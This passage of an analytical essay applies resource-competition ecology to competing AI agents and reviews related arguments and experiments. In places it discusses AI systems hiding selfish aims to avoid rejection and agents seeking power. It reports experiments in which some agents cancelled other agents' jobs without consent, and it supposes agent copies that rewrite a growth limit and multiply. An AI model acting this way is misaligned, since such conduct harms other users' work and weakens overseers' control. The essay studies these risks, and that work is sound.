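Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel (2025), in *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems*, modelled cooperators that live partly in a slimy film, which holds the enzyme near the cells that made it. They added cheaters to about 100,000 simulations in which the cooperators could survive on their own. Both cooperators and cheaters survived in 74 per cent of the simulations, and the cheaters disappeared in 13 per cent. The population collapsed in only 56 simulations.

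AI agents may come to depend on shared goods such as open-source software or a marketplace's reputation for honest work. An agent whose other costs are low could help maintain these goods and still outlast rivals that contributed nothing. But the successful cooperator in the theorem is an expansionist, since it contributes enzyme and then grows as far as its food allows. The theorem does not show that an agent could succeed in the same way if its contribution were to leave resources unused.

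### Needs that fall with size

So far we have assumed that a competitor's R* stays the same as the competitor grows. But AI agents could spend part of their income on lowering their R*, and large agents would gain more from doing so. Suppose a research project costs $1 million and saves one cent per job. An agent that does 100 million jobs a year would recover the cost in one year, while an agent that does 10 million a year would need ten.

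Suppose that E learns as it grows. Its K is 10 when its population is very small and falls by 0.3 with each added unit, reaching about 4 when E fills the vessel. F doesn't learn, so its R* stays at 0.25. E's R* starts at 0.526, equals F's when E has 17.5 units, and falls to 0.21 when E fills the vessel.

Whichever competitor is established can now keep the other out. An established F holds free resource at 0.25, and a small E dies out before it can learn anything. An established E holds free resource at 0.21, and a small F shrinks by about 1.2 per cent per period. When both start with 0.1 units, as in the original contest, E again takes an early lead, but this time it passes 17.5 units before the end of the fifth period and F never overtakes it.

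Learning also makes a low ceiling more dangerous for F. In the original model, F could stay at a ceiling of 2 units alongside E indefinitely. Now E grows large enough alongside this F to lower its own R* to 0.246, slightly too low for F to replace its losses. As F shrinks, E grows and learns more, which speeds up F's decline. A ceiling just above 2.25 units would have been safe, provided F had reached it before E filled the vessel. These numbers depend on the invented learning rate, but a small agent can't rely on an advantage in R* if its rival improves with size.

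Large organisations can become harder to run as they grow, so their needs may rise with size. This would limit their growth and could let both competitors survive. Finding out which effect is stronger for AI agents would require measurement.

R* can also change quickly in living things, without deliberate research. In *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*, researchers grew populations of the alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* for about 285 generations under different shortages. The R* for phosphorus fell by 43 to 85 per cent in all five populations that were short of phosphorus. E's R* would have to fall by just over half to match F's, so changes of this size could reverse the ranking.

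Results for other resources were less consistent. Among the five populations short of nitrogen, R* for nitrogen fell in two, rose in one and stayed about the same in the other two. In low light, none of the populations clearly improved, and two became worse. The researchers suggest that the populations' ancestors may already have been close to the best they could achieve. An AI agent might likewise greatly reduce its use of electricity but barely reduce its use of some other resource.

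If greater thrift always made an agent slower, E would have to give up some speed to become as thrifty as F. Microbes provide some evidence on the related question of whether fast growth lowers yield. *Laboratory evolution reveals a two-dimensional rate-yield tradeoff in microbial metabolism* describes eight *E. coli* populations that evolved for fast growth on glucose. Their growth rates rose from 0.7 per hour to between 0.95 and 1.10. Two of the evolved strains differed by only 3 per cent in growth rate but by 30 per cent in yield, so some fast strains wasted much less sugar than others.

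Reding (2017) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Some studies have found that faster-growing microbes have lower yields, others have found a weak relationship or none, and a few have found higher yields. These studies measure yield rather than R*, but they give little reason to expect that fast growth and frugality must conflict. E is the larger competitor from the first few periods until period 54, which might therefore be long enough for it to become frugal without becoming slow.

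### When rivals copy a cheap design

An AI company may not need to discover savings itself, because it can copy them. One method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026).

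The practice is widespread and no law specifically forbids it, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from building competing models this way. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official described it as Washington's main explanation for how China has been catching up, while two people who know the Chinese developers considered it one cause among several. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributed, because a developer that copies a rival is usually also doing its own research.

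Even if distillation explains only part of the progress, it weakens the advantage of scale. In the learning example, E cut its K by 60 per cent and F did not benefit. If F could copy the improvement and cut its own K by 60 per cent too, its R* would fall from 0.25 to 0.1. F would again be the more frugal and would win, provided it had no ceiling.

Copying can also take away a frugal agent's advantage. Many of the cheapest models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, performed well and were easy to adapt. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples.

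These companies obtained a frugal design without inventing it, and an expansionist could do the same. If E switches to F's design at period 20 of the original contest and then grows exactly as F does, their shares stop changing. E keeps about 90 per cent of the combined population, although F would have displaced E if E had kept its old design.

A cheap design can therefore spread without the agent that first used it succeeding. When a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the new copies belong to the company's lineage, which may be expansionist whatever the original developer wanted. The popularity of cheap Chinese models is evidence that low costs help a design spread, but it doesn't show who will end up with the most computing power.

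Legal barriers to copying work somewhat like the wall in the vessel. The two committee chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that companies would need years to remove the models later. If such rules spread, they would protect the developers that already have the best designs, whether or not they are frugal or have limited wants.

A satiable agent might do better without these barriers. Its ceiling already prevents it from excluding anyone, so it loses little if E copies its design and only matches its R*. But E has more to spend on research and may then improve the design. If the satiable agent can download or imitate each improvement soon after E makes it, it can keep its R* close to E's without paying for the research. If E keeps its improvements secret, the smaller agent will need secure property or customers of its own to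 survive.

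## Arguments and experiments about competing AI agents

R* does not appear in the main arguments about which AI agents competition would favour. But each argument relies on assumptions about which resource is scarce, what an agent needs to keep running, and who decides which agents to copy. Some of the disagreement arises because these assumptions differ.

### Selfish agents or tame ones

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his argument before criticising it. Natural selection acts on anything that meets three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals. Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet all three. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents most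 help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to deceive, seek power and have few moral scruples.

This argument concerns rates of copying, so it could apply in a boom as well as in a crowded market. In a crowded market, it holds only if scruples raise an agent's R*. Suppose a tenth of all jobs involve breaking the law, and a law-abiding version of F refuses them. It needs a resource level of 0.278 to break even, while an unscrupulous version needs only 0.25. If the unscrupulous version draws the resource down to 0.25, the law-abiding version's population halves about every 85 periods until it dies out.

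But the law-abiding version would survive if fines and lost customers cost the lawbreaker more than about 0.9 per cent of its capital per period. The lawbreaker might survive too, by taking the jobs that the other refuses. So the effect of honesty on an agent's chances depends on how often dishonesty is profitable and how reliably someone punishes it.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. A species is usually defined as domesticated if people control its reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and retire, and they will often reject systems that deceive them or seek power.

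Market competition need not undermine this. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines compete for passengers who care about safety. Regulation and better engineering have also made flying much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. AI is also harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has more uses and engineers understand its workings less well.

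An AI system that already had selfish aims might hide them to avoid rejection. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness Hendrycks set out to explain. Their objection to his argument is sound, but such deception would still be a risk if selfish aims can arise without natural selection.

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler writes that he doesn't expect AI to have a drive to survive by default. An animal that fails to preserve itself leaves no further descendants, but developers train a model by keeping changes that improve its performance on its tasks, and its own survival is not one of the targets. Drexler expects such systems to act when someone gives them a task, without pursuing goals of their own. He says language models could still act as if they wanted to live and gain power, because they learn from text by people who do and can imitate that behaviour. He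 is more worried about systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media algorithms do.

Drexler argues that people who consider dangerous agency inevitable have to show that it arises in every sufficiently capable AI, so he can rebut them by showing that some designs avoid it. That is a fair answer to a claim of inevitability, but when AIs compete, the safe designs also have to spread. Even a model with no desire to survive can belong to an expansionist lineage if its owner keeps starting new copies of it.

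Cattle illustrate this difference between individuals and lineages. They are docile, and dairy cows depend on people to manage them. But people have bred so many that, according to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals. Domestication is a reason to expect AI agents to be obliging, but there could still be many of them.

### Agents that control their own copying

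Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. Such systems would be like domestic animals that had gone feral, and selection could favour selfishness. Even then, the two philosophers think highly intelligent systems might plan their own development rather than leave it to natural selection.

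The R* rule could apply either way, because competitive exclusion doesn't require evolution. F displaces E without either of them changing. An agent that plans its expansion carefully still uses up resources that others need. Foresight would help the losing agent only if it led that agent to improve, make an agreement or move to another resource.

The essay *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* uses an invented story to describe how such a contest might unfold. An engineer gives a coding agent $50 and leaves it to look for freelance work. Its first job pays $40 and uses $30 of computing. The agent has instructions to start a copy of itself whenever its balance exceeds $150, giving the copy $50 and everything it has learned. One descendant uses computing so efficiently that it can underbid its rivals and still make a profit. After six months, thousands of agents compete for too few jobs,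 profits almost disappear and some lineages die out.

The story closely follows the R* rule, with paid work as the limiting resource. If a descendant could do the $40 job with half the computing, it would break even at $15, a price at which the original agent would lose money. But the instruction to copy itself matters as much as the low cost, because an equally efficient agent that never made copies would remain a single freelancer.

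The story also includes agents that escape the crowded market by selling their own software, which gives them a second resource. Others take payment in advance and disappear. These swindlers can survive on a smaller amount of honest work than their rivals, but they raise costs for all the other agents, who then have to check whom they are dealing with.

### What buyers select for

As long as people buy the services of AI agents, the scarce resource is human demand. An agent that needs very little computing power will still fail if nobody hires it. Buyers therefore influence which agents succeed by deciding which ones can compete for their work.

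They can also make restraint profitable. In the earlier example, two AI services charged $6 and $8 to translate a document. Suppose the $6 service sometimes guesses, so buyers spend $3 checking each translation, while the $8 service admits when it is unsure and needs only 50 cents of checking. The total costs are then $9 and $8.50, so the more careful service can win. If buyers can't tell which service guesses, they will probably choose the $6 one. In a market, domestication favours only qualities that buyers or regulators can recognise.

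A customer benefits from an agent that tells the truth, but gains nothing directly when the agent's owner declines to run more copies. Once the existing copies are busy, the next customer has to go to a rival. Buyers worried about depending on one supplier might split their orders, which would give small lineages some protection. Otherwise, buyers' choices could produce agents that are honest, obedient and part of a rapidly expanding lineage.

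### Matching an expansionist's strategy

Other arguments concern agents that want resources so that they can shape the long-term future. In an influential version, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) asks whether people could keep up with an AI that didn't share their values. The assumption is that, for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people of similar size could "steal" (imitate) it with a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much.

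Christiano starts with a world in which AI with conflicting values controls 1 per cent of resources and people control the rest. If the people split into 99 groups that each compete as well as the AI does, all 100 competitors should finish with equal shares. In the R* model, this corresponds to competitors with equal R* values. Christiano credits the underlying argument to Jessica Taylor.

A satiable group falls behind because it chooses not to compete. If the 99 groups stay the same size while the AI doubles its resources every year from unclaimed supplies, the AI will have more than all of them combined in less than seven years. In comments on his essay, Christiano wrote that he worried less about people opting out than about people handing their resources to an AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

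Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, doubted that people could imitate strategies too subtle for them to understand. An AI that faithfully followed its user's wishes might also have to act on the user's mistakes, and would then do worse than one free to ignore them. Christiano replied that he meant less specific wishes, such as gaining influence and staying in control of it. They didn't settle how an AI could respect a confused user and still compete with a ruthless rival.

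Even a group that understands its rival perfectly may be unwilling to copy it. Writers on AI sometimes call values "locust-like" if they favour only growth and consuming resources. Most agents want resources for some further purpose, and pursuing that purpose uses up some of those resources. If F spent 2 per cent of its capital per period on things it valued, its R* would rise from 0.25 to 0.316. An otherwise identical agent that spent nothing would then displace it, with F halving about every 35 periods.

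F could keep pace by postponing its spending. But it would start to lose ground once it used its resources for anything other than keeping pace, unless it could protect its share by then. Bargaining might not help. Two agents that each want resources for later can both gain by agreeing not to waste them, but an agent that values rapid consumption for its own sake has no reason to accept such an agreement.

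The basic R* model doesn't penalise this kind of waste, because yield doesn't affect which competitor wins. Secure property or a ban on building locust-like agents could protect less wasteful ones. A ban would have to cover everyone who could build such an agent, and a government able to enforce it might abuse that power. Locust-like agents would also be hard to identify in advance, since an agent that plans to spend later behaves much like one that never will.

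### Variety and cooperation

A more hopeful argument is that fierce competition in nature has produced great variety, as among plankton, and has often favoured cooperation. When a species becomes very common, natural selection favours others that specialise in exploiting it, and its waste or its body may feed new species. Cooperative groups can defeat isolated individuals, and human values such as kindness and honesty may have spread partly because they held groups together. AI agents might develop similar values if they had roughly equal power, dealt with one another repeatedly and remembered who had cheated.

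This argument is well supported as an explanation of why one type of agent might not replace all the others. In resource-ratio theory, it amounts to adding limiting resources, or losses that increase as a competitor becomes common. But variety doesn't imply that any type limits its own growth. Each species of plankton still multiplies whenever conditions allow, and its numbers stop rising because of shortages or predators.

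Cooperation can also help a group expand. Suppose some AI agents share tools and vouch for one another's work, so that each needs fewer jobs to break even. This makes them harder to displace, but it also lets them survive in markets too crowded for outsiders. The rough equality that supports cooperation may also disappear if one lineage pulls far ahead before the others can organise, as E does in the first few periods.

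### Groups that leave resources unused

Experiments with AI agents can test some of these assumptions, such as the R* rule's assumption that competitors use a resource until little of it is left. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that language-model agents often fail to do this, even when each has a clear reason to use the resource.

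In one simulation, 16 agents each had one job to finish on either of two servers within four rounds. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then process six jobs per round. Server B could process two jobs per round throughout. A shared status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed Server A as down after the server had recovered.

Agents often failed to discover A's recovery. In one condition, groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9 per cent of their deadlines. Adding a 69-word explanation that A could recover, but not when, reduced this to 6.8 per cent.

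The researchers then showed nine agents a record of a successful job at A before the final round. The two servers could complete eight jobs together, but four of the five models sent almost all their requests to A and completed about six. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B, the smaller server, and completed an average of 4.88. If each agent had independently chosen A with 74 per cent probability and B otherwise, the average would have been 7.40.

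In a further test, giving each agent a different random number, without saying how to use it, helped two of the four models.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | Same number for all nine agents | A different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

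Across all groups, Sol's agents chose A in 160 of 216 decisions with shared numbers and 158 of 216 with separate numbers. The gain came from how those choices were distributed within each group. Agents given a shared number tended to make the same choice, while those with separate numbers varied more in their choices.

Identical copies can therefore interfere with one another. If eight agents choose A, a ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. An agent that behaves differently from a large fleet has an advantage while it is rare, even if it is no more frugal. This works like self-limitation, since the fleet's members harm one another more than they harm the outsider, and it could allow a modest rival to survive.

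But developers might easily remove that room. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, adding a random number to each prompt was enough to do so for two models. Crowding also did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the agents had an extra round. Because every agent left after finishing its one job, the experiment can't show what happens when successful agents expand.

### When holding back pays

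Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gave seven agents an explicit choice between using a resource and holding back. The agents were based on small language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. The resource's capacity ranged from one to six agents, and an overload occurred when more agents tried to use it than it could serve. The agents played 500 rounds at each capacity, and Johnson repeated each set of rounds 20 times. The agents knew how many had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, but not its capacity.

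When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, the more sophisticated populations, which combined different models with learning from experience, overloaded it more often than the simplest one did. When capacity was higher, they almost never overloaded it. Johnson also cites a separate test in which larger commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game.

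The comparison under scarcity favoured the simplest population from the start, because Johnson programmed its agents to try for the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Average demand therefore matched capacity. A city that wanted to copy this for electric-car chargers would have to know both numbers and keep them up to date. The result supports setting a suitable limit in advance more than it supports using less intelligent agents.

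When there was capacity for only one agent, the most sophisticated population caused an overload in 91.5 per cent of rounds, but agents that followed their model's forecast still won 84.2 per cent of the time. In an overloaded round, each agent that had held back gained a point and each that had tried lost one, so at least nine in ten of these agents' wins must have come from holding back.

That apparently encouraging result for modest agents follows from the scoring. In Johnson's game, restraint earned as much as successful use of the resource, whereas a freelancer who turns down work in a crowded market avoids some costs but earns nothing and still has to pay rent. The game also had no bankruptcies, and winners couldn't use their points to add copies.

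### Agents that interfere with one another

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a more realistic shortage. In one of their four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each gave an agent a queue of jobs, and the agents shared one overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In one example, the jobs needed 288 million tokens but the budget was 100 million. The team measured the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result.

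| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving every user | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Greed doesn't fully explain why the separate agents failed. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. The inactive agents might have seemed modest from their token use alone, but they left their users' work unfinished. Larger teams also lost value by spending tokens on jobs they never finished.

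Agents running GPT or Qwen models stopped or reduced other agents' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. The researchers used a Claude model to judge consent and didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it.

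The basic R* model leaves out behaviour such as cancelling rivals' jobs, which may let an agent keep the budget for itself even if it needs more tokens than they do. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams running different models and found that restraint varies between models. They didn't put an aggressive model and a restrained one in the same team, so their results don't show how much restraint disadvantages an agent.

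They also added a team leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. When they told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent serving everyone. In teams like these, the leader's priorities could matter more than any agent's R*. A company could similarly protect a modest agent by guaranteeing it part of the budget.

### Populations that grow and evolve

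The agents in these three experiments couldn't turn success into growth, but *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations that could. It follows a tradition that includes Tierra and Avida, early programs in which self-copying pieces of code evolve through mutation.

Their largest simulations contained more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. The agents had no set goal. They moved around a grid, collecting water, energy and "biomass", the material every agent needed to exist. An agent with enough to spare could create a slightly altered copy of itself. Total biomass was fixed, so an agent could reproduce only with biomass no other agent was using.

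In a coastal world, agents that wandered onto land often couldn't find their way back to water and died there. Their biomass stayed on land, where other agents couldn't safely collect it. In one run without a compass, the population declined as this biomass built up, and died out after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run with a compass, by about step 150,000 some agents had evolved to collect biomass on land and return to the water. That population lasted for the full two million steps.

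The second population survived because it could reach more of the resource. We can't tell whether its agents also had a lower R*, because the team didn't measure the least biomass on which each type could persist. The run still shows how a shortage can develop while the resource is plentiful. Populations in larger worlds were also less likely to die out, so a small simulation could make a type of agent look less viable than it would be in a bigger market.

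Evolution could have produced simulated agents that rarely reproduced. But the agents suffer increasing damage as they age and eventually die, so a lineage that never reproduces disappears, however few resources it needs. For a lineage to keep a constant size, each agent would have to leave one surviving descendant on average. A software agent that its owner can repair and restart can persist without descendants. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to satiable AI agents, even though its agents reinvest their surplus.

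### A direct test of satiable agents

None of these experiments compares a lineage that stops acquiring resources once it has enough with one that reinvests everything. The simulated job market proposed earlier to test whether R* predicts the winner could make this comparison if the researchers capped the size of one lineage.

The simplest version would use the same AI model for both lineages, so that their needs were equal. Suppose 1,000 paid jobs arrive each day, the software divides them evenly among all running copies, and each copy needs eight jobs a day to cover its computing costs. One lineage starts a new copy whenever it can afford to, while the other stops at 20. The theory predicts 125 copies in total, with the satiable lineage keeping its 20 and the other growing to 105. If the satiable lineage shrank instead, staying small would have a disadvantage that the basic model leaves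 out, such as having less experience to learn from.

The researchers could then change how many jobs each lineage needs to break even. If the satiable lineage needed only five a day, it should make more profit but still have 20 copies. If its rival improved until it needed only four, the rival should expand to 250 copies and drive out the satiable lineage. These predictions distinguish low needs from limited wants, because changing a lineage's needs should affect whether it survives, while changing its wants should affect its size.

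Repeating the experiment in a growing market would test influence as well as survival. If the number of jobs rose by 10 per cent a month, the satiable lineage's share of copies should fall from 16 per cent to about 5 per cent within a year, provided its rival could expand fast enough to meet the demand. Another version could let buyers choose agents by price and past performance, to show whether they reward honesty and whether they turn to the expansionist when the satiable agents are fully booked.

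The ceiling also needs testing. The software could enforce it in half of the runs, and in the rest it could be an instruction that agents pass on to their copies and can rewrite. If copies dropped the instruction and then multiplied, the result would be better evidence of how well limits survive copying than of whether a satiable lineage can compete.

Such a test could be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens to run 74 of their scenarios once with teams of Claude Opus 5, and a contest between lineages would need many more rounds. Researchers could use cheaper models, or replace most of the work with simulated jobs of known cost. They couldn't safely save money by stopping early, since E still had most of the population 50 periods into its contest with F.
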